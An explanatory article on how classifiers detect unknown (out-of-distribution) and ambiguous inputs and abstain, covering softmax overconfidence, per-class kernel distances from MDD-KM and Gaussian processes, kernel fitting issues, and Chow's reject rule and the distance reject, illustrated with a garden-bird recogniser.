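# Class-wise kernel scores for detecting unknown and ambiguous inputs, and how classifiers use them to abstain

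## Why a classifier needs two ways of declining to answer

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one item on a fixed list of classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are phone apps that name a bird from its call. Most classifiers are built from examples instead of hand-written rules. *Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2017) describes the general method. People gather objects whose class they already know, called training samples, and turn each one into a list of measurements, called features. They then run an algorithm that fits a function from features to classes, and hope that the function also gives the right class for new objects. For a bird call, the features might be pitch and duration. In a neural network, a classifier made of many layers of simple adjustable calculations, the features are usually numbers that the network itself computes before it gives a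 class.

A recogniser for two garden birds, the blackbird and the great tit, is trained on a few hundred labelled recordings of each and usually names the bird correctly. If a nightjar calls, both possible answers are wrong, because the training samples included no nightjars. Suppose also that blackbirds and great tits give much the same thin, high whistle when a hawk passes over. For this whistle, either answer could be right, and the recogniser can do no better than guess.

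The nightjar recording is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data. The whistle is an ambiguous input because it fits two or more of the trained classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls declining to classify such inputs novelty rejection and ambiguity rejection, respectively. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) uses the terms outlier abstention and ambiguity abstention. In Schuster's example, a photograph of a cat is an outlier for a classifier of dog breeds, and so is a dog in the snow if all the training pictures were taken in summer. An OOD input therefore need not come from a new class. For example, a blackbird recorded through a closed window might be OOD.

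Detecting outliers and detecting ambiguous inputs require different information. Schuster points out that spotting an outlier usually requires no labels. The nightjar recording stands apart from all the training recordings, whichever species made them. The whistle is close to many training recordings, and only their labels show that they come from different species. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a filter that runs before the classifier, without access to it, can therefore catch novel inputs but is of little use against ambiguity.

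### What a sum of one hides

Most classifiers report a probability for each class, and the probabilities sum to one. This is reasonable if the input certainly belongs to one of the classes. If it may belong to none of them, the probabilities leave out how well it fits each class on its own. The invented numbers below illustrate this. Each fit runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a recording matches one species, regardless of how well it matches the other. Each probability is the fit divided by the total of the fits in its row.

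| Recording | Fit to blackbird | Fit to great tit | Probabilities (blackbird / great tit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird song | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% / 5% |
| Shared whistle | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% / 50% |
| Nightjar, first recording | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% / 50% |
| Nightjar, second recording | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% / 1% |

The whistle fits both species and the first nightjar recording fits neither, yet each comes out at fifty-fifty. The result is worse for the second nightjar recording. Its score for blackbirds is low, but its score for great tits is a hundred times lower, so the division gives blackbird a probability close to 1.

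Neural networks usually compute their probabilities with a function called softmax, which takes the exponential of each class's raw output and divides it by the total. Adding the same amount to every raw output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so raw outputs of 6 and 6 give the same probabilities as −6 and −6. Softmax therefore discards the overall level of the outputs, which might have indicated that the input fits no class well, and no summary computed from the probabilities can recover it. The usual summary is predictive entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that entropy is high both for inherently ambiguous inputs and where the model lacks knowledge, so it cannot distinguish the two on its own. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution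 Detection* (2025) makes the same point about two-class outputs, where a value of 0.5 can reflect overlapping classes or sparse training data.

A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains the false certainty in the table's last row. It applies to the common type of network whose units output zero for negative values and pass positive values through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's raw output is a linear function of the input. When an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it moves outwards in a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, one class's output normally grows faster than the rest, so the gap widens without limit and the probability of that class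 approaches one. This holds for almost every starting input, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Refusing to answer when the highest probability is low therefore does not screen out these inputs.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are limited, although Hein and colleagues cite earlier reports of networks giving confident answers to unrelated pictures. They also prove a contrasting result for radial basis function networks, in which each raw output is a weighted sum of similarities to the training samples. Far from all the samples, every similarity shrinks towards zero, the raw outputs become equal, and with K classes each probability tends to 1/K. This removes the false certainty, but unknown inputs can still be confused with ambiguous ones, because with two species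 each probability tends to one half, the same value the whistle gets.

*A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) includes an audit in which neural networks trained on 24 sound classes processed recordings from the Zambezi Valley, where none of the 24 occurs. The audit compares the highest softmax probabilities on these recordings with those on familiar material, on the reasoning that a reliable classifier should be uncertain about the valley recordings. This comparison can expose false certainty, but low probabilities would not show whether the sounds were unfamiliar or just resembled several classes at once.

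One solution is to stop requiring the scores to sum to one. BirdNET, a bird-sound classifier, does this by applying a separate yes-or-no classifier to each species, and *Localized time-frequency representation learning for bioacoustic classification in complex soundscapes* (2025) contrasts it with a softmax classifier. BirdNET can give high scores to several species for one recording, occasionally the maximum of 1.0 to more than one, even when only one bird is present. Separate classifiers can therefore indicate that a recording fits two species, but they indicate less reliably that it fits neither. Each one learns a boundary between one species and the other sounds in its training data, and that boundary doesn't guarantee a "no" for a sound far from all of them.

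### Kernels and membership scores

The recogniser needs a membership score for each class, which measures how well an input fits that class based on its closeness to the class's own samples. Each score does not depend on the other classes' scores, and the scores need not sum to one. The fits in the table behave like membership scores.

A kernel is a convenient tool for building them. It is a function k(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns their similarity. The kernels of interest here give a value close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones. A standard choice is

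k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / ℓ²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two feature lists and ℓ is the length-scale, the setting that fixes how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. At a distance of half a length-scale the similarity is about 0.78, and at two length-scales it is about 0.02. Much depends on this setting. If ℓ is far too small, even a new blackbird song resembles none of the stored ones and everything looks unknown. If ℓ is far too large, every recording resembles every sample and everything looks ambiguous.

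The scores have a simple basic reading:

- If the input fits one class well, the classifier answers with that class.
- If it fits several classes well, the input is ambiguous.
- If it fits none, the input is unknown, that is, OOD.

The same three outcomes appear in methods without kernels. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes a method by Hechtlinger and colleagues that estimates how densely each class's samples fill each part of the feature space. The method outputs every class whose density at the input is high enough, which may be one class, several, or none. Hüllermeier and Brinker (2008) used "conflict" for regions where classes overlap and "ignorance" for regions with no samples.

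The result then depends on the threshold chosen for a good fit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman regard choosing this threshold as an inherent difficulty of outlier detection, and add that estimating densities well typically takes a lot of data. When a decision combines the scores of different classes, 0.8 for blackbird must also mean roughly the same thing as 0.8 for great tit. MDD-KM (multiclass data description based on kernel Mahalanobis distance), a method from 2021, uses a single kernel for all classes for this reason. Even reliable scores don't fully explain an input, since two high scores could come from a whistle that both species share or from a blackbird and a great tit calling at once.

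### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlap in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give both answers even odds, as with the coin, though they can look up the word but not the result of the next flip. A single probability cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, because heads has a probability of one-half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is unknown.

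Ambiguous inputs roughly correspond to aleatoric uncertainty and OOD inputs to epistemic uncertainty. The weakness of softmax is that it mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. This is a common criticism, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) lists published examples of it.

The match is inexact. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, but whether classes overlap depends on which features are measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added. Similarly, if blackbirds whistle slightly longer than great tits, measuring duration would resolve an ambiguity for a recogniser that measures only pitch. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Ambiguity can also arise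 from the wrong type of model. Hendrickx and colleagues give the example of a straight boundary fitted to classes that only a curved one can separate. A classifier may then abstain near the boundary as if the classes overlapped, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty from the choice of model as epistemic.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty need not shrink as data accumulate, even though it is supposed to. In Young's construction, every training sample has the feature value 0 and a label decided by a coin flip. At the feature value 1, a hidden switch determines the label. Samples at 0 carry no information about the switch, so even a million of them leave the label at 1 as uncertain as before, while a single sample at 1 removes the uncertainty. Young also considers the case in which a small share of the samples does come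 from 1. In that case, n samples help very little unless the share is at least about 1/n. Similarly, in the garden, a classifier learns nothing about nightjars from recordings of blackbirds, and if one recording in ten thousand contains a nightjar, it needs roughly ten thousand recordings to begin learning about them.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the meanings researchers have given them. Different papers have defined epistemic uncertainty in terms of density, information or variance, which are distinct quantities. The terms "OOD" and "ambiguous" describe only where an input lies relative to the training samples, and leave open how much anyone could learn about it.

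### Abstaining, deferring and keeping count

A classifier abstains when it gives no class label for an input, and defers when it also passes the input to a person or another system. A classifier with a single "not sure" output can do both, but whoever receives the input then has to work out what is wrong with it, because different problems need different remedies.

The remedy for the nightjar is usually more training data of the right kind, so someone records nightjars, labels them and adds a class. For the dog in the snow, Schuster suggests retraining on pictures from different seasons. More recordings of the shared whistle, however, would only confirm that both species make it. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the chosen features may lack the information needed to determine the answer. The recogniser then needs another measurement, such as a longer recording or a photograph, or help from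 a person who has some advantage over it. An expert who hears only the same short whistle may do no better. Confusing the two cases also wastes money. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that choosing examples for labelling by total entropy directs effort towards noisy inputs from which the model has nothing left to learn.

Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier answers. A recogniser that labels 900 recordings out of 1,000 has a coverage of 90%. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way of displaying this trade-off, a curve of error rate against reject rate. Choosing a point on the curve requires weighing the harm of an error against that of an abstention, a problem that C. K. Chow had formalised by 1970.

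Two further measures assess how well a detector identifies OOD inputs. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% acceptance) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower values are better. If a threshold that accepts 950 of 1,000 blackbird and great tit recordings also accepts 300 of 1,000 recordings of other species, FPR95 is 30%. Both measures compare familiar inputs with OOD ones, so a detector can score perfectly on both and still not help with the whistle.

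## How a per-class kernel score is calculated

Kalantari, Principe and Sieving (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification for multiclass data description*, introduced MDD-KM to find a few kinds of bird call in recordings that also contain others. For each class c, the method computes the kernel distance d_c(x), the part of input x that the training samples of that class leave unexplained. It is small for members of the class and large for strangers. In the usual notation, the formula is

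d_c(x) = k(x, x) − k_c(x)ᵀ (K_c + σ²I)⁻¹ k_c(x).

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the list of features of the new input, and k is the kernel.
- k(x, x) is the similarity of the input to itself, which is 1 for the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖² / ℓ²).
- k_c(x) is a column of numbers, the similarities between x and each of the n_c training samples of class c. The raised ᵀ turns the column into a row.
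- K_c is the matrix, or square table, of similarities between the class's own samples.
- I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- σ² is a regularising constant, zero or positive, which the formula adds to the diagonal of K_c. The raised ⁻¹ stands for the matrix inverse.

The subtracted term is the part of x that the samples account for. The inverse matrix corrects for samples that resemble each other, so two nearly identical blackbird recordings do not count as separate pieces of evidence. When k(x, x) is 1, the distance lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − d_c(x) is a membership score.

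### Distance from the class's samples

The formula comes from a problem in geometry. A kernel of this kind has a map φ that turns every input into a vector, and k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). The vectors belong to the kernel's feature space, which may have infinitely many dimensions, but the calculation uses only their inner products.

Take σ = 0 and try to rebuild φ(x) as a weighted sum of the vectors of class c, with a column of weights α. The squared error of the attempt is

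‖φ(x) − Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ)‖² = k(x, x) − 2αᵀk_c(x) + αᵀK_cα.

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives K_cα = k_c(x), so the best weights are α = K_c⁻¹k_c(x). Substituting these weights into the error gives d_c(x) = k(x, x) − k_c(x)ᵀK_c⁻¹k_c(x). The score is therefore the squared distance from φ(x) to the span of the class's samples (the set of all their weighted sums). *Convergence Guarantees for Adaptive Bayesian Quadrature Methods* (2019) proves the same identity. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) calls the similarity that remains after this subtraction the "residual kernel", and d_c(x) is its diagonal.

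A positive σ² adds a penalty of σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Minimising the error plus the penalty gives the full formula, so regularisation can only raise the score.

Whether d_c(x) can be nonzero depends on the kernel. With the linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xᵀx′, the feature space has only as many dimensions as there are features. Once a class has that many independent samples, they span the whole space and d_c(x) is zero for every input. For the Gaussian kernel, the exponential one above, *Kernel discriminant analysis and clustering with parsimonious Gaussian process models* (2012) gives the dimension of the space the samples span as the number of samples in the class, since each distinct sample adds a dimension. The full feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so a new input always has a part that the samples cannot reproduce.

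### A worked example with four samples

Suppose each recording has a single feature, class A has samples at 0 and 1, and class B has samples at 2 and 3. Let k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²) and σ = 0. The two class A samples have a similarity of e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so K_A has ones on its diagonal and 0.37 elsewhere.

An input at 0.5 has a similarity of 0.78 to each of the two samples of class A. The best weights are both 0.57, the subtracted term is 0.89, and d_A is 0.11. Because the two samples partly duplicate each other, leaving out the inverse matrix would raise the subtracted term to 0.78² + 0.78² = 1.21 and make the score negative.

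The table compares the scores with a common alternative, in which a classifier adds up the kernel values for each class and divides each sum by the total for all classes, so that the results add up to one.

| Input x | d_A | d_B | Normalised kernel sums (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 94% / 6% |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% / 50% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | under 0.0001% / over 99.9999% |

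At 6, the similarity to the nearest sample is about 0.0001 for class B and about 0.00000000001 for class A, so the division produces the same false certainty as for the second nightjar recording. Both kernel distances round to 1.00, so the input fits neither class.

The input at 1.5 fits both classes moderately well. It would count as ambiguous with a threshold of 0.5 but as unknown with a threshold of 0.2. It lies in the middle of a gap where neither class has samples. Where both classes have samples, as with the whistle that blackbirds and great tits share, both scores would be close to zero and the choice of threshold would matter less.

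### Gaussian-process variance

The same formula gives the predictive variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. The model treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal, with the kernel as their covariance, so similar inputs tend to have similar values. The variance of the function's value at x is k(x, x) before any measurements, and d_c(x) after measurements at the samples of class c with noise of variance σ².

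A single noiseless sample shows why. If two quantities have variance 1 and correlation r, knowing one leaves a variance of 1 − r² in the other. The correlation is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, which leaves a variance of 0.39, but only 0.0001 at a distance of 3, which leaves a variance of almost 1.

The variance formula does not use the measured values. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026) warn in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* that the variance can therefore be a poor guide to the true error when the model suits the function badly. For class membership, the same property is useful because the positions of the samples are enough, and nobody has to invent a function and measure it. Once the kernel is fixed, the samples of class B do not affect d_A, since the Gaussian process for class A uses only samples from class A.

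Pramanick and Karvonen also interpret d_c(x) without using probability. Suppose a function's value at x is predicted by a weighted sum of its values at the samples. With σ = 0 and the best fixed weights, d_c(x) is the largest possible squared error over all functions whose size, as defined by the kernel, is at most 1. This error depends on how densely the samples surround x. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) gives upper bounds on the variance that fall as the gaps between samples near x shrink, and they fall faster for smoother kernels.

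### Kernel Mahalanobis distance

The "KM" in the method's name refers to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a class's mean, relative to the class's spread in that direction. A song 200 hertz above the average blackbird pitch is unusual if blackbird songs typically vary by 50 hertz, but it would be ordinary if they varied by 300.

A kernel version measures the same thing in the feature space. It needs a centred kernel, which subtracts the class mean from every vector before taking inner products:

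k̃_c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − (mean similarity of x to the class) − (mean similarity of x′ to the class) + (mean similarity among the class's samples).

Let d̃_c(x) be the kernel distance computed with k̃_c in place of k. The class's spread is its covariance matrix in the feature space, and adding σ²/n_c to the diagonal makes that matrix invertible. A standard identity for matrix inverses then gives

squared kernel Mahalanobis distance = (n_c / σ²) × d̃_c(x).

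The two quantities rank inputs in the same order within one class, but the factor n_c makes them differ between classes of different sizes. Kalantari and colleagues cite Pekalska and Haasdonk's 2009 proof of the link between the variance and the Mahalanobis distance. Their algorithm uses the uncentred kernel, and they accurately describe its score as "related to" the kernel Mahalanobis distance. *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (2024) develops the centred version as a detector, also computed entirely from kernel values.

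Leaving the kernel uncentred helps when there are several classes. Far from all samples, the uncentred score of every class approaches the same upper limit, k(x, x) = 1, whereas the limit of the centred score depends on how tightly the class is packed. With σ = 0, the centred limit is about 1.68 for class A in the example and 1.10 for a class of ten samples that barely resemble each other. With centring, an input far from all samples would therefore seem to fit the scattered class better.

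### Fitting the kernel without unknown inputs

The length-scale ℓ, the regularising constant and the signal variance, which multiplies the whole kernel, all need values. Developers can usually try several settings and keep the one with the fewest errors, but here the training data contain no inputs from unknown classes, so they can't count how often the classifier wrongly accepts one. Kalantari and colleagues therefore use an artificial task to choose the settings. They give every training sample, whatever its class, the target value y = xᵀx, the sum of its squared features, and choose the settings with which a Gaussian process best accounts for these targets. In the four-sample example, the targets would be 0, 1, 4 and 9.

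The quantity to minimise is

yᵀK⁻¹y + log det K,

where K is the regularised kernel matrix of all N training samples together. Apart from constants, this is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, the probability density that the Gaussian process gives to the targets. The first term is large when the targets vary in ways that the kernel makes improbable. The second, the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, falls as the samples become more alike in the kernel's terms, so it favours long length-scales. Because xᵀx changes smoothly, the authors expect the fit to favour settings that give nearby inputs similar values.

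This procedure needs no OOD samples, but it also doesn't use the class labels, so it doesn't choose a length-scale based on how well it separates blackbirds from great tits or excludes nightjars. The fitted value depends on the shape of xᵀx, which in some cases results in a poor choice.

The case is clearest when the feature vectors have unit length, as they do in many neural networks. Then xᵀx equals 1 for every sample. Karvonen and Oates (2022) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* that, for a wide family of kernels, constant targets without noise make the best-fitting length-scale infinite. Their proof covers the Gaussian kernel only for a single feature, but the same conclusion follows directly for that kernel when the feature vectors have unit length. The first term then never exceeds exp(2/ℓ²), which approaches 1 as ℓ grows, while the determinant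 falls towards zero, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity. With an infinite length-scale and no regularisation, every input would score zero for every class.

A related problem can occur even when the targets vary. With one feature, σ = 0, and the signal variance fitted along with ℓ, the loss for n samples with target x² behaves like n(5 − n) log ℓ at long length-scales, so with six or more samples it falls without limit as ℓ grows. A positive regularising constant prevents this by keeping the determinant away from zero. The fitted length-scale may therefore depend heavily on a constant whose stated purpose is numerical.

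Pramanick and Karvonen prove that, for certain functions smoother than the Gaussian kernel, the fitted length-scale grows without bound as the number of samples n increases. Their theorem does not cover polynomials such as x², and they report that earlier work on powers of x studied the length-scale only numerically. For one group of functions, they guarantee growth at least proportional to √(log n). This minimum rises by a factor of only 1.4 between 100 and 10,000 samples. Their result also covers leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the settings by predicting each sample's target from the others, so switching to it would not remove the problem.

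Karvonen and Oates (2022) find that a prior distribution on the length-scale keeps the estimate finite if it makes very large values improbable enough, but that the prior then largely determines the estimate. In *GP-Adapter*, Saito, Ogata and Hiroi (2026) instead cap the likelihood when they fit a separate Gaussian process to each class with every target equal to 1.

### Comparing scores across classes

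A developer could instead train an independent one-class model for each species, but Kalantari and colleagues object that the resulting scores would have different scales. In earlier dissertation work, Kalantari converted each model's scores to ranks, but ranking needs a lot of data. It is least reliable for poorly fitted models, where samples are few, and a single badly normalised model can outweigh all the others. MDD-KM fits one kernel to the pooled samples and uses it for every class. The scores are then squared distances in a single feature space, so Kalantari and colleagues conclude that they are directly comparable.

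The scores share units and, without centring, a ceiling, but typical members of different classes can still get different scores. Suppose the example also has a third class, C, with samples at 10 and 14. An input at 12 lies midway between them, just as 0.5 lies midway between the samples of class A, yet d_C(12) is 0.999 and d_A(0.5) is 0.11. If songs of class C vary that much, a shared length-scale makes most of its new members look unknown.

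*Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Sung and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate Gaussian process to each class instead of using a shared kernel, because samples from other classes can distort the settings and make the predictions worse. Each class has its own length-scale for every feature. Each also has its own threshold, so raw scores don't need to be comparable across classes. A shared kernel is attractive when classes have similar spreads or too few samples for separate fits. When spreads differ, it is safer to base decisions on thresholds calibrated for each class on additional samples than on raw distances.

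Such thresholds cannot come from the scores of the training samples. With σ = 0, every training sample has a distance of zero from its own class, so a threshold set there would reject almost every new member. Chen and colleagues suggest fitting the Gaussian process to, for example, 80% of the samples and setting the threshold with the rest. When samples are scarce, each one can be left out in turn. An identity in Pramanick and Karvonen gives the left-out sample's score without refitting, as the determinant of the full kernel matrix divided by the determinant of the matrix without that sample. For either sample of class A this score is 0.86, far above the 0.36 at the midpoint between the classes, so two samples are too few to set a sensible threshold.

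### Regularisation and mislabelled samples

Suppose someone labels a nightjar recording at 6 as class A. With σ = 0, d_A(6) drops from 1.00 to 0, and an input at 6.5 has a distance of 0.39, about the same as the point midway between the real classes. The wrong label makes inputs near 6 look like members of class A, and their distance from class B remains 1.00, so the classifier would answer A instead of abstaining. The mislabeled sample also has a target of 36 in the fit, compared with 0, 1, 4 and 9 for the others, so it can shift the kernel settings for both classes.

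Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that MDD-KM is sensitive to outliers in the training data. To reduce the effect, their bird-call system smooths the features over time at an earlier stage of processing.

Regularisation makes an isolated sample count for less. If n samples lie at exactly the same point, the distance there is

d = σ² / (n + σ²).

With σ² = 1, the score at a sample's own position is 0.5 if there is one sample there and 0.09 if there are ten. The score now depends on the number of nearby samples as well as their distance, so a single mislabelled recording lowers it less than ten consistent ones do. But this helps only where genuine samples are dense. With σ² = 1, the input at 0.5 has d_A = 0.49, hardly better than the 0.5 at the stray sample. Raising σ² also favours large classes, since a typical input gets a lower score if its class has ten recordings at that point than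 if it has one.

The same count applies if a regularised model ends up with an extremely long length-scale, because all the samples then behave as if they coincided. Karvonen and Oates (2022) derive a variance of 1/(1 + n/σ²) for this limit, which is the same expression in another form. Every input gets the same score, which depends only on how many samples the class has.

The published MDD-KM algorithm writes the regularised kernel as k(x, x′) + σ². Taken literally, this would add σ² to every entry of the matrix, not only the diagonal, and would not achieve the stated purpose of making the matrix safely invertible. If two samples are identical, their rows in K_c are identical too, and they stay identical when every entry grows by the same amount. Adding σ² only to the diagonal makes the rows differ. The algorithm's notation agrees with the diagonal form if σ² applies only when the kernel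 compares a sample with itself. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) likewise defines a new kernel for noisy observations, whose independent errors contribute only to the diagonal.

### Length-scales and the reach of the Gaussian kernel

The next table recalculates the original four-sample example with other settings. Each cell gives d_A and d_B.

| Setting | x = 0.5 | x = 1.5 | x = 6 |
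|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 0.25, σ² = 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| ℓ = 1, σ² = 0 | 0.11, 0.99 | 0.36, 0.36 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| ℓ = 10, σ² = 0 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.12, 0.02 |
| ℓ = 1, σ² = 1 | 0.49, 0.99 | 0.70, 0.70 | 1.00, 1.00 |

As expected, all three inputs look unknown at a length-scale of 0.25 and ambiguous at 10. Pramanick and Karvonen call the variances at these length-scales under-confident and over-confident, respectively. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) helps explain the over-confidence. As the length-scale goes to infinity, Gaussian-process regression turns into polynomial or spline regression, depending on the kernel. A polynomial's values on a small interval determine its values everywhere else, so there is little reason for the variance to be high far from the data.

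With the Gaussian kernel, this can happen even at a moderate length-scale if there are enough samples. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, show that its variance can shrink where there are no samples. In one of their calculations, the samples fill only a corner of a square, yet the variance is practically zero well outside that corner. For a single feature and σ = 0, they prove that the variance on an interval falls faster than exponentially with the number of samples, wherever in the interval the samples lie. If the interval is half as long as their length-scale ℓ, defined by exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²), five samples keep the variance below 0.0006 throughout, even if all five are clustered at one end.

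Three samples are enough to show the effect. In the original example, d_A at x = 2 is 0.85. Adding a sample to class A at 0.5 lowers it to 0.73, even though the new sample is further from 2 than the existing one at 1. With the kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the score at 2 is 0.86 both before and after, because with one feature and no noise, the score outside the range of the samples depends only on the nearest one. This kernel belongs to the Matérn family, whose kernels are less smooth than the Gaussian. For Matérn kernels, Karvonen and Oates (2026) prove a lower bound on the variance that depends on the distance to the nearest sample, so the variance can shrink to zero only where samples come arbitrarily close. They recommend Matérn kernels of low smoothness as a default.

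OOD detection depends on the score staying high away from the samples, so a fall in variance there is a problem. Fitting the length-scale does not solve it, because a shorter length-scale slows the fall both near the samples and far from them. In practice, the risk is greatest with few features and many samples. With several features, the explicit rates require the samples to contain a grid, and the number of samples needed for the same effect multiplies with each added feature. A network with hundreds of features and a few dozen samples per class is far from that regime. When σ² is positive, the variance still provably tends to zero if the samples keep filling some region more and more densely, but the proof gives no rate.

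The smoothness of the Gaussian kernel also causes numerical problems. When samples are close together relative to the length-scale, the rows of K_c are nearly identical and rounding errors ruin the computed inverse. Karvonen and Oates (2026) find that even eight evenly spaced samples can be too many for double-precision arithmetic. Software often adds a small constant to the diagonal of K_c by default, 10⁻⁸ in one popular package and 10⁻⁶ in another. This stabilises the calculation, but Karvonen and Oates object that it changes the model merely to make a questionable kernel usable.

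### The cost of the matrix inverse

Inverting an n × n matrix by standard methods takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the number of samples multiplies the work by eight. Each class needs one inversion, after which scoring an input takes time proportional to n_c². Fitting a shared kernel takes the most computation, because the matrix covers all N samples from all classes and the optimiser has to process a new one for every setting it tries. Methods that fit each class separately don't build this pooled matrix. For 1,000 classes of 16 samples each, the class matrices in GP-Adapter have a total of 256,000 entries, while the pooled matrix would have 256 million.

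Kalantari and colleagues say that matrix inversion is the obstacle to using MDD-KM on large datasets, and leave sparse versions to future work. A sparse approximation uses a small number m of representative samples instead of all n, which typically reduces the time from n³ to nm². When σ = 0, fewer samples span a smaller space, so an input's distance from that space can only stay the same or grow. If class A keeps only its sample at 1, d_A rises from 0.36 to 0.39 at x = 1.5, and from 0.11 to 0.39 at x = 0.5. Discarding samples can therefore make a class member look unknown, but it can't make an unknown input look like a member. A sensible way to choose the samples is to keep adding the one with the largest remaining distance from those already chosen.

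Other approximations can err in the more dangerous direction. Some replace the kernel with a simplified version built from the m representatives. If the replacement also applies to the first term of the formula, k(x, x), that term shrinks towards zero for inputs far from every representative. The distance then shrinks too, so an input unlike any known class appears to fit every class perfectly.

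## When a classifier should abstain, in theory

A classifier needs a rule to turn membership scores into decisions. Research on such rules began with probabilities, in work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) weighed errors, rejections and correct readings against each other in a single measure of risk. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is the usual reference for what researchers now call Chow's rule.

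### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs t. Answering with class i has an expected cost of 1 − P(i | x), the probability that i is wrong, and this is lowest for the most probable class. The classifier should therefore answer with that class if

1 − maxᵢ P(i | x) ≤ t

and abstain otherwise. If the costs come in other units, t is the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of an error, as Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, explains. If checking a recording by ear takes one minute and correcting a wrong label later takes five, t is 0.2, and the recogniser should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. With M classes the most probable one always has a probability of at least 1/M, so the rule never abstains if t is above 1 − 1/M. For two species that limit is 0.5.

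Chow also found a relation between the error rate e(t) and the reject rate r(t):

e(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds − t·r(t).

The right-hand side contains only reject rates, which can be measured without labels. Suppose the recordings' chances of error are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. At t = 0.2 the recogniser rejects 60% of the recordings, and the formula predicts that it will answer 4% of all recordings wrongly, or one in ten of those it answers.

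All this assumes the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in estimated probabilities make Chow's rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

Chow's rule handles the shared whistle well. Each species has a probability of one half, so the recogniser abstains whenever the penalty for abstaining is below 0.5. But the second nightjar recording gets a probability of 99% for blackbird, so the recogniser classifies it as a blackbird. The rule does reject the first nightjar recording, whose probabilities happen to be equal, but Dalitz regards such rejections as a side effect. Adding "unknown" as a class doesn't help either, because the training data contain no information about how that class is distributed.

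### The distance reject

Dubuisson and Masson (1993) called Chow's option the ambiguity reject and added a distance reject for inputs far from every class. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, state it in terms of the mixture density

f(x) = Σᵢ P(i) f(x | i),

where f(x | i) is the density of class i at x and P(i) is the share of inputs that belong to the class. The classifier abstains if f(x) is below a threshold. Dalitz describes the simplest version as a limit on the mean distance to the k nearest training samples. The two versions are close relatives, since neighbours are far away where the density is low.

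Boatas and colleagues wanted a car to detect when its catalytic converter had worn out. They had measurements from a fresh converter and from one aged to the legal emission limit, but none from converters in between, because ageing them on a test bench was too expensive. They estimated the densities with Parzen windows, which average a kernel over the samples. Their system rejected an input as ambiguous if neither class reached a probability of 0.7, and as distant if the density was below 0.02. The training data included neither half-worn nor ruined converters, but only a ruined one needs replacing, so they marked out a separate region of the feature space for each. They had not yet measured the false-alarm rate.

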